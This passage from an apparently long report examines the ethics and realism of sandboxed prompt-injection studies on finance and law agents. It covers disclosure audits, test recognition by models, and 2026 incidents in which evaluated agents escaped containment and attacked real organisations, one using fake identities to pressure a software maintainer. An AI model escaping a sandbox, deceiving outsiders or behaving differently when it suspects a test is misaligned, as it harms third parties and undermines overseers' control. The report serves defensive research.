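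Partly in response to that case, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022. NDSS has one too. According to Hantke and colleagues, reviewers flag a paper, one or two committee members question its authors, and the committee then advises the programme chairs, who make the decision. Unlike an IRB, such a committee sees the finished paper and can consider the effects of publishing it. But by then it is too late to change the experiment, and the committee usually sees only the papers that reviewers flag. One interviewee said that the worst ethical problems tend to be in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them. Researchers who test attacks only in a sandbox could easily make this mistake.

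### When consequences and rights disagree

An author can complete the whole stakeholder analysis and still not know what to do, because the principles can conflict. Kohno and colleagues, a team of two security researchers and a moral philosopher, constructed dilemmas in which consequentialist and deontological ethics give different answers. In the version of consequentialist ethics they use, the right action is the one whose results have the greatest net benefit. Deontological ethics starts from duties and rights that good results do not override, such as the right to make decisions about one's own body.

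In their first dilemma, researchers find a vulnerability in a wireless medical implant. Nobody can fix it because the manufacturer has gone out of business, and the scenario assumes that nobody will ever exploit it, even if it becomes public. If the researchers disclose it, some patients may have the implant removed out of fear and lose its medical benefit. Someone who looks only at consequences would keep quiet, since disclosure risks that harm and prevents no attacks. But someone who starts from rights would disclose, because patients are entitled to know about the device in their bodies and decide for themselves.

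Another dilemma concerns data stolen from a company that sells AI software for employment decisions. Studying the data might reveal unfair bias and benefit the public, but the people in it never agreed to have their information examined. In the last dilemma, a peer reviewer finds that a confidential paper describes a serious flaw in their own employer's product. Telling the employer could protect many users but would break the confidentiality that peer review depends on. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that this problem might not have arisen if the researchers had planned from the start to report the flaw to the company. The USENIX rule on reporting before submission has the same effect.

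The implant case is the most useful comparison for attacks on agents. Suppose researchers find that an accounts agent sometimes follows instructions in planted notes, and that its developer has no complete fix. A consequentialist might withhold the finding if publishing it would cause more fraud than it prevented. Someone reasoning from rights would say that firms are entitled to know about a weakness in software that controls their money, even if some of them then give up a useful tool.

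The comparison fails because it assumes that nobody will exploit the flaw. The main reason to hesitate over publishing an attack on an accounts agent is that it might expose people to fraud, and those people have rights too. Publishing the finding without the payload removes some of the conflict between their rights and the right to know. A firm deciding whether to keep using the agent needs to know that the weakness exists and how serious it is, but it doesn't need the exact wording of the note. The right to know is therefore a strong argument for publishing the result, but a much weaker one for releasing the attack.

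Kohno and colleagues want researchers to recognise when they disagree because they are using different frameworks, and warn them against choosing a framework because it supports a decision they have already made. They don't argue for either framework themselves. USENIX similarly asked authors to explain their choice when principles pointed to different decisions.

### Safeguards in the laboratory, few for the public

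The audit closest to this report's subject is by Happe and Cito, who examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about AI agents that break into computer systems. They found 35 in Scopus, a database of academic publications, and 19, all preprints, among papers that cited two early works in the field. They scored each paper on eleven points derived from the Menlo Report and the 2026 conference rules, such as whether its authors mentioned dual use. Happe did the main scoring and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models scored the papers independently, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

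In 91% of the papers, the authors described safeguards for the experiment, such as a sandbox or a person who had to approve the agent's commands. In 57%, they recognised that someone could misuse the system, but they reported a concrete measure against misuse in only 15%. A measure counted as concrete if the authors reported a vulnerability or a bypassed safety control, restricted access to the code for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to attacks by language models. Of the 31 papers whose authors recognised the risk, 24 had no such measure.

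Counting general security advice, such as hardening a system, raises the 15% to 33%. The share rises to 70% under Happe and Cito's most generous assumption, that every team that said nothing about releasing its code was withholding it to prevent misuse. As Happe and Cito also point out, the 15% measures only what authors reported, and some may have taken precautions they didn't mention. They describe a missing item as a gap in reporting, not as evidence of misconduct.

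Teams published their code for 39% of the papers and included attack prompts in the paper itself for another 11%. For 7%, they said they had withheld the code or limited access to it for security reasons. Teams that released material were more likely to acknowledge dual use than those that didn't (70% against 44%).

Few authors explained their decision to publish. They discussed both benefits and harms in 44% of the papers, but explicitly weighed them and stated a decision in only 7%. In 17%, the team had bypassed a model's safety controls to make the agent attack, and none reported telling the model's provider. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see such bypasses as a by-product of the work rather than something worth reporting.

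All 54 of these papers build agents that attack, whereas the studies in this report attack agents that do office work. None of the 54 is about attacking a finance or law agent. Happe and Cito also excluded benchmarks, so a study like APEX-Harm would not have qualified. Their results therefore apply to sandboxed attacks on professional agents only by analogy.

Both groups of researchers run a dangerous procedure in an isolated environment and then publish something that works outside it, so the analogy is good in that respect. The risks of release are less alike, because anyone who downloads an attacking agent can direct it at a new target, while a planted note may work only on certain models and tasks. The opportunities to warn someone also differ. Only one of the 54 papers reported a new vulnerability in the traditional sense, so most teams had no such flaw to report, whereas a team that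 attacks a commercial model usually knows which company developed it. It is reasonable to expect a similar gap between recognition and mitigation in papers on professional agents, but not to assume that the ratio is also four to one.

### Audits of the wider field

Lent and colleagues studied attacks on language models themselves, which is closer to this report's subject, though most of the papers they reviewed are older. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, for types of attack such as backdoors and the reconstruction of private training data, and collected 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024. For each paper, they recorded whether the authors discussed ethics, dual use and misuse, reported the flaw to a company, and released their code. If the relevant sections didn't mention disclosure, Lent's team searched the whole text for words such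 as "contact" and "company" before recording that there was none.

They concluded that neither harm minimisation nor reporting to vendors was common. They compared researchers in this field to "gray hat" hackers, who break into systems without permission in order to improve security and have only their own judgement to guide them. The comparison fits publishing a sandboxed study better than running one, because nobody needs permission to attack a simulated office, but researchers who publish are deciding on behalf of people who have no say. The disclosure figures need careful interpretation, because some of these papers may have tested methods or open models for which there was no obvious company to notify.

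In the largest audit, Sri Ramulu and colleagues reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences in 2024. Three researchers scored the first 30 papers together, then two of them continued in batches, with regular meetings to resolve doubts. After 460 papers, one person scored each remaining paper, and the lead author checked a random tenth of the total.

They found no discussion of ethics in 839 papers (73%). Many of these were theoretical or proposed better system designs, and may have had little to discuss. Of the 116 papers with human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 (about 21%) of the other 1,038. Sandboxed attack studies belong to the group without human subjects. Authors evidently discuss ethics much more often when an ethics board might ask questions than when the possible victims are outside the study.

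Disclosing vulnerabilities was the most established practice in technical papers. Authors mentioned it in 257 papers, but discussed balancing or reducing risks in only 159 and named the Menlo Report in only 36.

Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 security researchers, whom they found largely through their own professional network. Most interviewees found ethics hard to define and tended to weigh harm against benefit. One thought it could be unethical to avoid a small harm if it meant giving up a large benefit. People who agree to an interview about ethics are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so the typical researcher may think about it less. The interviews also suggest that researchers may discuss ethics more than their papers show, so the 839 papers may not all reflect neglect.

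Whether researchers notify anyone may also depend on whether they describe the problem as one of security or privacy. Koch and colleagues compared 23 security papers with 19 privacy papers, all from 2018 to early 2026 and all by researchers who had looked for real problems. Researchers reported notifying those responsible in 16 of the security papers (70%) but only 4 of the privacy papers (21%). The exact gap is uncertain because the samples are small and Koch and colleagues used different search terms to find them. A likely explanation is that most calls for papers at ten conferences over the same period contained nothing specific about disclosure, and none explicitly required it for privacy problems.

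This matters for professional agents because many attacks on them leak information. If a law agent copies a client's file into a folder that other staff can open, researchers could call it a security vulnerability or a privacy failure. They are currently much more likely to tell someone about it if they call it a security vulnerability. Koch and colleagues don't conclude that privacy researchers should just copy the security practice. A company that collects too much data may be doing so on purpose, and a private warning would give it time to hide the evidence. But an agent's developer and deployer normally both want attacks on it to fail, so the case for telling them is the same whether an attack steals money or a client's file.

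### Will the new rules change practice?

None of these audits shows how well researchers comply with the 2026 rules, because most of the papers they examined are older. Lent et al. and Sri Ramulu et al. covered papers only up to 2024, when the leading security conferences recommended a discussion of ethics but did not require one. Happe and Cito describe their results as a baseline from before regulation. They doubt that the rules will close the gap, because a team can meet most of them by listing who might be harmed, without doing anything to prevent it. They want conferences to ask authors what concrete steps they took and what harm they accepted. The 2026 USENIX rules came close to this by requiring a list of unmitigated harms.

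More than half of the 20 researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed said that writing the compulsory ethics section helped them think about their work. One programme chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because papers are rejected over formalities. Two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. Requiring the section can increase the number of ethics statements without changing what teams release, so future audits will need to check the released files and ask vendors what they received.

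## Do sandbox results hold for deployed agents?

Sandbox results hold only partly for deployed agents. A sandbox can show that a model will follow a planted instruction, but the loss to a real firm also depends on approval rules, bank checks and software that researchers usually leave out. These omissions can make the measured risk too high or too low. This uncertainty affects the case for publication, because claims that a study will help real firms, or that it won't help real fraudsters, are claims about deployed agents.

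### From success rate to loss

Suppose the joinery firm from the invoice study has a much bigger folder of invoices and a rule that a person must approve every payment. The agent opens the planted note in half of the runs. It requests the fraudulent payment in 40% of those runs, and the approver lets 25% of these requests through. The share of attacked tasks in which money leaves the account is:

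0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%

Testing in a sandbox without the approver would give a figure of 20%. If the sandbox also put the note directly in front of the agent, the figure would be 40%. All three figures are correct, but only the 5% measures actual losses.

Each rate in the calculation applies only to the runs that reached that step. The 25% is how often the approver accepts requests that have already fooled the agent. This may be much higher than the approver's error rate on fraud in general, since a note that convinces an agent may also convince a person. If the approver accepted 60% of these requests, the firm would lose money in 12% of attacked tasks.

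The 5% also doesn't measure how often anyone attacks. If fraudsters plant a note in one task in a thousand, the firm loses money in 5 of every 100,000 tasks. But a fraudster who attacks 20 separate tasks would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because an approver who catches one fake note will look harder at the next.

### What the simulation leaves out

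Approval is only one of the things that a sandbox can omit or simplify, and each can bias the result in either direction.

| Omitted or simplified | Measured risk is too high if | Measured risk is too low if |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | a real approver would refuse the payment | the simulated approver never makes a mistake |
| Fraud monitoring | the bank would block the transfer | the simulated monitor has clues that a bank would lack |
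| Access controls | the real agent has no permission to do what the attacker wants | the real system holds passwords or files that the sandbox lacks |
| Other traders | buyers would absorb the agent's sale | other agents would sell at the same time |
| Messy documents | the agent would never find the planted note | irregular paperwork would make a forgery look normal |
| Test recognition | the model plays along because it thinks nothing is real | the model is more careful because it suspects a test |

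Payments show most clearly why sandbox results may not hold for deployed agents. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) includes 35 imitation applications of the kind that finance staff at a construction company use, such as accounting software, payroll and bank portals. When an agent calls a payment tool, the tool checks the details, logs the call as not executed and returns a message that the payment is waiting for human approval. The balance doesn't change. The log shows that the agent requested a payment, but not whether a manager or bank would have stopped it. Srivastava chose this design because a finance agent should prepare payments and leave the decision to a person, and warns that a high score doesn't justify letting an agent move money unsupervised.

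All the benchmark's results so far come from these imitations. Srivastava also plans a version with copies of the real software and another with read-only links to live services, but neither exists yet. Running the same tasks on the imitations and on the real software would directly measure how closely the imitations match it.

A small technical choice can decide the result. An early version of CFAgentBench offered all tools through one general command. One model adapted, but another kept calling each tool by its own name and scored close to zero. In an attack study, this failure would have made the second model look almost perfectly safe.

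The documents in most sandboxes are also too tidy. Srivastava describes construction firms where the same subcontractor appears under four ID numbers and three spellings, so an agent that matches names can pay the wrong company even when nobody is attacking it. In the invoice study, the fraudster's account stands out because it isn't on the approved list, and it would stand out less in a real firm with an outdated list. But messy work can also stop an agent from processing genuine invoices, in which case it may never reach the fraudulent one. Two of the three models Srivastava tested completed only 3% of their attempts at coding invoices and holding payments.

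A reviewer's error rate can depend on what the agent tells them. In *ReguSim*, a simulated trading environment, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to review 128 orders that broke the simulator's rules. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, accepted 8 of them. When it could also read the trading agent's reasons, it accepted 19, and when the researchers added an instruction to check the order, it accepted 2. The other three models showed no clear change. These reviewers were models, so the numbers don't transfer to people, but a human approver who reads a confident explanation from an agent faces a similar problem.

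Luo and colleagues also asked models to spot market manipulation in synthetic trading records. The models' scores fell by 8 to 18 percentage points when neutral names replaced account names that revealed the account's role. A sandbox that kept the revealing names would make monitoring look too effective. But the sandbox's monitor can also be weaker than a bank's. A simple statistical detector, trained on 900 labelled examples, scored 89% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while the language models scored 61% to 71%.

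In the same simulator, an average of 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders broke a rule or exceeded what its account allowed. None of those orders went through, because a program outside the model checked every order. The reported violation rate would therefore be 8.9% if a study counted attempts, but zero if it counted only completed violations.

### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control simulated robots, compared episodes in which a model's written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test with the remaining episodes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes with signs of suspicion and 39% of the others. The other two open-weight models also behaved unsafely less often when their reasoning showed such signs.

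If suspicion makes models more careful, simulations understate the risk in deployment. The comparison doesn't prove that it does, since models may become suspicious when the danger is most obvious. Suspicion can also make a model less careful. In one episode, a model guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with a hazardous pour. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes overall, and the GPT models in the study revealed their reasoning too rarely to tell what they suspected.

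Models are less likely to suspect they are being tested when a test looks more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared real conversations with GPT-5.2, simulated deployments and traditional handmade tests. On three measures of test recognition, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, while the rates in handmade tests were much higher. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) instead runs the model inside the software that people actually use to deploy it.

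Realistic wording and software may not be enough to keep a model from suspecting a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some tasks are suspicious in themselves, because nobody yet uses a model for anything with such stakes. Paying a supplier's invoice is less suspicious, but an invented firm with forty neat invoices and one strange note might still look like a test. Small cues can matter a great deal, as the "adversarial" label did for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Wang and Saxena's news study.

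Real data is the best source of realism, but using it conflicts with the usual ethics statement that a study used only synthetic data. Some deployment simulations start from real conversations with the personal details removed. A researcher who did the same with a bank's emails could no longer make that statement. AISI's researchers reduced this problem by summarising records of their own staff's work with a coding agent into new tasks.

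### The same attack in simulation and live

The most direct test of a sandbox's fidelity is to run the same attack there and on a live system. *GitInject* (2026) does this for agents in software pipelines, which automatically check and release code after each change. It runs a set of injection attacks on GitHub's live infrastructure and recreates them in three simulators, including AgentDojo. Of the 69 combinations of attack, model and user task that it could match across all four settings, 14 succeeded live and 55 failed.

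The simulators made errors in both directions. Six attack tasks depended on things that exist only on a real GitHub machine, such as an access token stored in a configuration file, so the simulators could not represent them properly. Two others worked in simulation but could not work live, because GitHub's setup put the token out of the agent's reach or blocked the connection to the attacker's server. The simulators did detect simple attacks when they had modelled all the necessary tools. This suggests that simulation is more reliable for attacks that need only a document and a mailbox than for attacks that depend on how a particular company has set up its systems.

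Some tests fall between simulated tools and a stranger's live system. For *LivePI* (2026), researchers ran an OpenClaw agent on a rented server with a live browser, test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a real cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited balance. They argue that a simulated mailbox may record an attempt to send an email but miss details such as the contacts, the attachments and whether the message arrived. Their setup can capture these details, and the wallet's limited balance caps any financial loss. However, a mistake could reach outsiders through the live accounts. The setup also lacks a bank's approval rules and fraud checks.

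Results also go out of date as models change. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) took types of attack from papers that reported success rates of 42% to 98% and tested handwritten versions on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 multi-step attacks through a web browser succeeded, which puts the true rate below about 2.6% with 95% confidence. Yet similar handwritten attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100% of the time in a coding benchmark. A success rate from one model and type of work may therefore not apply to another. Saban attributes much of the earlier success to attack text that researchers had optimised by machine, so the browser result doesn't show that the newer models would resist a determined attacker.

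### Recreating real incidents

Another way to check a simulation is to recreate events that happened outside it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected public reports of incidents involving agents, including accidents and researchers' demonstrations of attacks on real products. Their system, ROGUE-AI, recreates each incident offline with synthetic data, along with a control version that lacks only the reported cause.

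A coding agent from the company Replit once deleted a customer's production database. In a recreation of the incident, the software tests and the live site share a database, so the agent wipes the live data when it runs the tests. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. If the agent causes harm only in the recreation, the report's explanation of the incident is probably right.

The team built 108 replications of 96 incidents and reproduced the harm in 89% of them. This figure makes the match with current agents look closer than it is:

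| How the harm reproduced | Replications |
|---|---|
| With at least one of five current models, in the main runs | 57 |
| With an older or weaker model | 23 |
| After the team changed the replication | 16 |
| Not reproduced | 12 |

A replication counted as successful even if harm occurred in only one session. The five models caused harm in an average of 18% to 33% of sessions, depending on the model, compared with no more than 1% of control sessions. The low control rate is the stronger evidence because it links nearly all of the harm to the cause under test.

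Twelve replications rebuilt public prompt injection exploits of real products, but the five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The malicious text had reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so a lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The gap is also partly due to improvements in models. When the team later reran eight of these exploits, five worked on GPT-4.1-mini, an older model. Missing product details also mattered. Four exploits depended on the product displaying an image in the agent's reply, which sent data to the attacker without a click. A sandbox that displayed only text would have made those products look safe.

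Wang and colleagues also ran ten of the replications, all about destructive actions such as deleting files, in two developer products. OpenAI's Codex CLI caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, the same as its model in the team's own test software. Anthropic's Claude Code also caused harm in 3 of 30, compared with 4 of 30 for its model in the test software. These rates are close, but all of the harm in the products came from a single incident. For the other nine, the results match mostly because nothing went wrong in either setting. The team also turned off the products' approval prompts, so no user had the chance to refuse a harmful action.

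A separate test of approval used a simulated user who agreed only to actions that the task required. No model caused harm in this test, but real approvers are less consistent. Approval also interfered with the agents' work. GPT-5.6 Luna finished its task in 7 of 27 sessions (26%) with approval, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defence. A firm that found approval too slow might tell staff to approve more freely.

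The published attacks in the collection also differ greatly from the reported losses. The collection includes 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, and 76 of them were prompt injection. It also includes 72 incidents that harmed someone, of which only 2 were prompt injection and 62 involved no attacker. Prompt injection may so far be a smaller practical problem than the research suggests. But firms have reasons to keep successful fraud quiet, and may not know that an injection caused it, so public reports could miss many cases.

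### Agents trading real money

Wang and Saxena's simulated market crashed because hundreds of agents read one fake headline and sold together. It was unclear whether real trading agents would behave so uniformly. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, which reports on a trading event they ran. For 21 days, 3,505 agents traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens with their users' money, making about $20 million in trades. Users could set a strategy and limits, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades.

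The agents did crowd into the same trades. On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought one token within an hour, although the agents couldn't communicate. Each purchase raised the token's price momentum and trading volume, which other agents then saw. In the largest rush to sell, agents sold one token 438 times, typically 9.5 seconds apart. An earlier event with play money had produced similar rushes, so the simulation did predict this behaviour.

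Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 sell cascades, but their threshold was low compared with ordinary activity. They defined a cascade as ten or more accounts selling the same token within ten minutes, and their totals imply an average of about eight actions per token every ten minutes. They also found that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods that included both purchases and sales of the token. This suggests that different instructions and holdings can keep some agents buying while others sell, though a period with one purchase and a hundred sales would also count.

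The study had no attacker, so it provides no evidence about fake news. All the agents also used the same model and prompt template, which probably made them more alike than agents from competing firms would be. The study's evidence on controls is more directly useful. The agents could submit trades but couldn't withdraw money, and software outside the model enforced a maximum trade size. An injected instruction to send the money to a fraudster would therefore have failed even if the model had followed it. The size limit gave less protection, since users could set it anywhere from 5% to 100%.

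The team found many problems before launch, in tests with thousands of simulated situations and repeated trading. In one set of tests, the agents cited rules they had made up in 57% of their decisions to sell. Changing the instructions reduced this to 3%. A detailed simulation can evidently reveal faults worth fixing without predicting how much money they would cost.

### Is a sandbox either too real or not real enough?

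These limits create a dilemma for authors who justify publication by saying they tested their attacks only in a sandbox. If the sandbox closely resembles real deployments, the attacks may also work outside it, so publishing them could cause harm even though the experiment didn't. If it doesn't resemble them, the attacks may be useless to criminals, but the results may also be too weak to help anyone defend a real system.

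Authors who promote their study as realistic can't reasonably dismiss concerns about it by saying the sandbox was artificial. Chen and colleagues copied the official interfaces of real services so that their findings would transfer to real settings. If they succeeded, their attacks should transfer too. Results from a large public red-teaming competition also suggest that attacks transfer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that successful attacks often carried over to other agents and tasks.

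A sandbox can be faithful in one respect and not in another, so fidelity is not the single quantity that the dilemma requires. The invoice study, for example, could use the same commercial model as a real accounts agent but an invented bank. Its planted note might then work on the real agent, even though its success rate would be a poor guide to a real firm's losses. This is the worst combination for releasing the note, because a fraudster would get text already tested by the researchers, while the firm would get only an unreliable estimate of its risk.

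A study can be useful without predicting real losses, contrary to another assumption in the second half of the dilemma. It can test why an attack works, as ROGUE-AI does with its matched controls. Those controls can't be used to estimate how many companies will lose a database, but they give good evidence that sharing a database between software tests and a live site is dangerous. A company can check whether it shares a database in this way without learning how to attack anyone.

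A sandbox test of a defence can also hold for deployed agents if the defence works for a reason that doesn't depend on the invented data. Wang and colleagues recreated an attack in which an outside supplier changes a tool after the user has approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the system remembered approval by the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it checked a digital fingerprint of the tool's description before each use. Changing the description changes the fingerprint but not the name, whether the data is real or invented. A deployer could adopt the check without seeing the malicious description.

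Stopping one attack doesn't show that a defence is secure, however. With checks on the agent's tools, such as lists of permitted actions, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm in 6 of 154 sessions. When the researchers adapted the attacks to those checks, it caused harm in 17 of 76. A single working bypass is enough to show that a defence fails, provided the sandbox runs the same defence as the real product. Such a finding is useful to both defenders and attackers, which again raises the question of how much detail to publish.

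To avoid the dilemma, a paper that reports a success rate and a working payload also needs at least a comparison with live agents, a mechanism that readers can look for in their own systems, or a defence they can use.

### Testing a live bank with permission

Authorised live testing avoids much of the fidelity problem because the real approval steps and monitoring are in place. Banks already do this for conventional cyberattacks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires designated financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which a skilled team imitates the firm's most likely attackers, at least every three years (Regulation Tomorrow). The European Central Bank (2025) presents its framework for these tests, TIBER-EU, as a way to meet DORA's requirements safely. Unlike TIBER-EU, the European Commission's *RTS on threat-led penetration testing* (2025) is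 legally binding. Its rules on scope, method and supervision took effect in 2025. The Maltese financial regulator's *Comparing the TIBER EU Framework with Other Established Non EU TLPT Frameworks* (MFSA, 2026) covers similar schemes outside the EU.

The tests differ from a sandboxed study in almost every respect:

- **Consent:** The bank authorises the attack, and a small control team of its own staff manages it. For a designated bank, the test is compulsory, so its choice is mainly about how to carry it out. The staff who defend its systems don't know about the test in advance, and nobody asks the customers whose data is on those systems.
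- **Scope:** The test covers live systems that support critical or important functions, as Khalil, in *TIBER-EU Explained*, a guide from a security company, describes. A staged environment doesn't qualify, according to Few-Wiegratz (2026), in *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, so a sandboxed study could help testers prepare but couldn't replace the test.
- **Supervision:** A public authority oversees the process. For the largest banks in the euro area, it is the ECB. The active attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers must report within four weeks of its end, as *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full* sets out. Attackers and defenders then go through the attack together.
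- **Confidentiality:** The bank gives the authority a summary of the findings and a plan to fix them. DORA also requires contracts with outside testers to ensure that their handling of the results creates no risk for the bank.

Keeping the results of a live test confidential protects the bank, but other firms with the same weakness may never hear about it. Everyone can read a published sandbox study, though they can't be sure how well it describes their own systems. Live testing is therefore a good way to find out whether an attack works on a particular bank, but it doesn't replace publishing what other firms need to know.

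DORA doesn't yet have a specific test for AI agents. It selects systems by what they do, so a test could include an agent that supports a critical payment service. But the rules don't require testers to try prompt injection on the agent, and many testers may lack the experience to do so. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) cites a review of 69 papers on conventional cyber red-teaming, none of which described an attack on an AI component. The review also covered 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none of which described the preparatory stage where testers and the system's owner agree on targets and limits. The paper calls for cyber and AI red-teamers to work together. Until they do, a bank could complete a full DORA test without anyone planting a false invoice for its accounts agent to read.

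## Can the experiment itself harm people outside the sandbox?

An experiment can harm people outside the sandbox if the agent can reach them. The payment tool in the invoice study only edits a table, so no real firm could lose money during the runs. But between January and July 2026, models from four AI developers attacked real organisations during tests. All of those tests measured hacking skill, and the organisers had either allowed internet access or failed to prevent it. Most finance and law benchmarks simulate their tools and don't ask the agent to break into anything, so such an accident is much less likely there. But if an ethics statement says only that the experiments were sandboxed, readers can't tell how unlikely it is.

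### How much contact does the agent have with the world?

The table ranks test environments by how much contact they have with the outside. A container is a sealed-off part of a computer where an agent can run programs.

| Environment | What can leave it | What can go wrong | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools simulated in code | Nothing, if the tools only read and edit invented records | A tool turns out to contact a real service | Check the tools' code; use no real passwords or account numbers |
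| Container without a network | Nothing, unless the isolation fails | A program reaches the host computer or a service that other machines share | Use a separate machine; share no services or passwords; test the isolation |
| Live model interface | Every prompt and document the model reads | Private data or attack text ends up in the provider's systems | Use synthetic data and a dedicated account; switch off any built-in web search |
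| Internet access | Anything the agent can send | The agent contacts, deceives or attacks real people | Permit only listed addresses; watch the runs live; cap spending; have someone ready to stop them |

A study can combine these levels. A typical finance or law study pairs simulated tools with a live commercial model, so the payments stay in the sandbox while the invoices and the planted note go to the provider. The agents in APEX-Harm also ran scripts, some of them malicious. A fake mailbox can't contain a script that opens its own connection, so a study like that needs an isolated container too. If the software around the agent has network access, as it did in *Blocking at the Boundary*, the set-up is safe only if the agent has no way to act except through the simulated tools.

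Few studies of professional agents need internet access, though LivePI used it to check that messages arrived. Internet access used to be standard in AISI's hacking tests, but after an accident of its own, AISI decided that researchers must justify it.

### The containment failures of 2026

The largest failure happened at OpenAI in July, when agents in internal cyber evaluations got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and some private data. They also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform.

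Hugging Face caught the attack itself. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July. The company connected it to the intrusion the next day, notified Hugging Face, and disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to catch the problem. One of its teams had seen an agent use the internet without permission in late May. In early July, OpenAI repaired a shared service that the agents had disrupted, then resumed the evaluations without understanding what the agents' behaviour meant for containment.

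The next group of failures involved a single contractor, Irregular, which tests unreleased models for AI developers. Its environment should have been closed, but a misconfiguration left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company's models did there. In one case, a model took several hundred rows of data from a real company that shared a name with the invented target. In another, a model published a malicious program that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

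Anthropic found the first three cases by searching the records of 141,006 runs, a review it began on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. Four days later it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two it reached hadn't noticed anything. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

An OpenAI model attacked a real website in Irregular's environment after mistaking it for the simulated target. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and the affected third parties were also notified, according to OpenAI (2026). Meta said its model exploited a weakness in a third-party service after Irregular's misconfiguration gave the model internet access (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta would not give NPR (2026) more detail about what the model did, so it is unclear how that attack came to light, although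 Irregular says it made sure that affected parties were notified.

Google's model got into three companies' systems in May, also during an Irregular test that should have been offline. Irregular told Google in late July, and Google then contacted the companies. A spokesperson said Google also notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The incident became public in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. Google told the Guardian it had seen no need to disclose the incident publicly because the model had done no damage, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). This leaves the organisation responsible for the accident to judge whether it harmed anyone.

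In the British case, unlike the others, the internet connection was not misconfigured. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI let the agents go online to download tools. They had permission to attack only a simulated network, but they were given no explicit rules for using the internet. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in what works out to 9 of its 43 runs.

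In the worst of the AISI runs, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI later told GitHub, the GitHub users the agent had dealt with, other affected parties and the models' developers.

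AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But this maintainer, like the Linux maintainers in the University of Minnesota study, had to deal with deliberately harmful code without having agreed to take part in an experiment. Unlike the Minnesota researchers, the researchers here had not planned this.

In six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, or about 1 in 23,500, the model attacked outsiders, compared with 1 in 12 at AISI. AISI had deliberately opened the connection, its exercise was very hard, and errors in the task sometimes made it look impossible to solve within the rules. Neither rate is a sensible estimate for an accounts agent reading invoices. But the comparison suggests that such attacks can go from rare to common when researchers change the model, the task or the network settings, so a safe record with an older set-up is limited reassurance.

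### Evidence that the sandbox held

Before July, Anthropic believed that these evaluations were sandboxed and could have written so in good faith. Its prompts told the models that they had no internet access. But the statement would have been false, because the actual runs didn't match the plan. "All experiments were sandboxed" has the same weakness in any paper, because readers can't tell from it whether anyone checked.

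An absence of complaints is weak evidence that the experiment harmed no one, because most victims may not know that a research agent was in their systems. Reading a few transcripts doesn't help much either. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the failures occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, reading 100 random transcripts would give less than a 1% chance of finding one.

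A short, specific statement would be enough for the invoice study. The researchers could say that the four tools make no network connections, that the agent couldn't run code, and that the only outside traffic went to the model's provider. They could publish the tools' code so that others could check most of this, and they wouldn't have to publish the planted note.

If the agent can run programs, the claim that the sandbox is isolated needs more support. Researchers can try to connect to an outside address from inside the environment before the first run and after any change to it. Anthropic thinks careful checks of every route to the internet would have helped expose its problem sooner.

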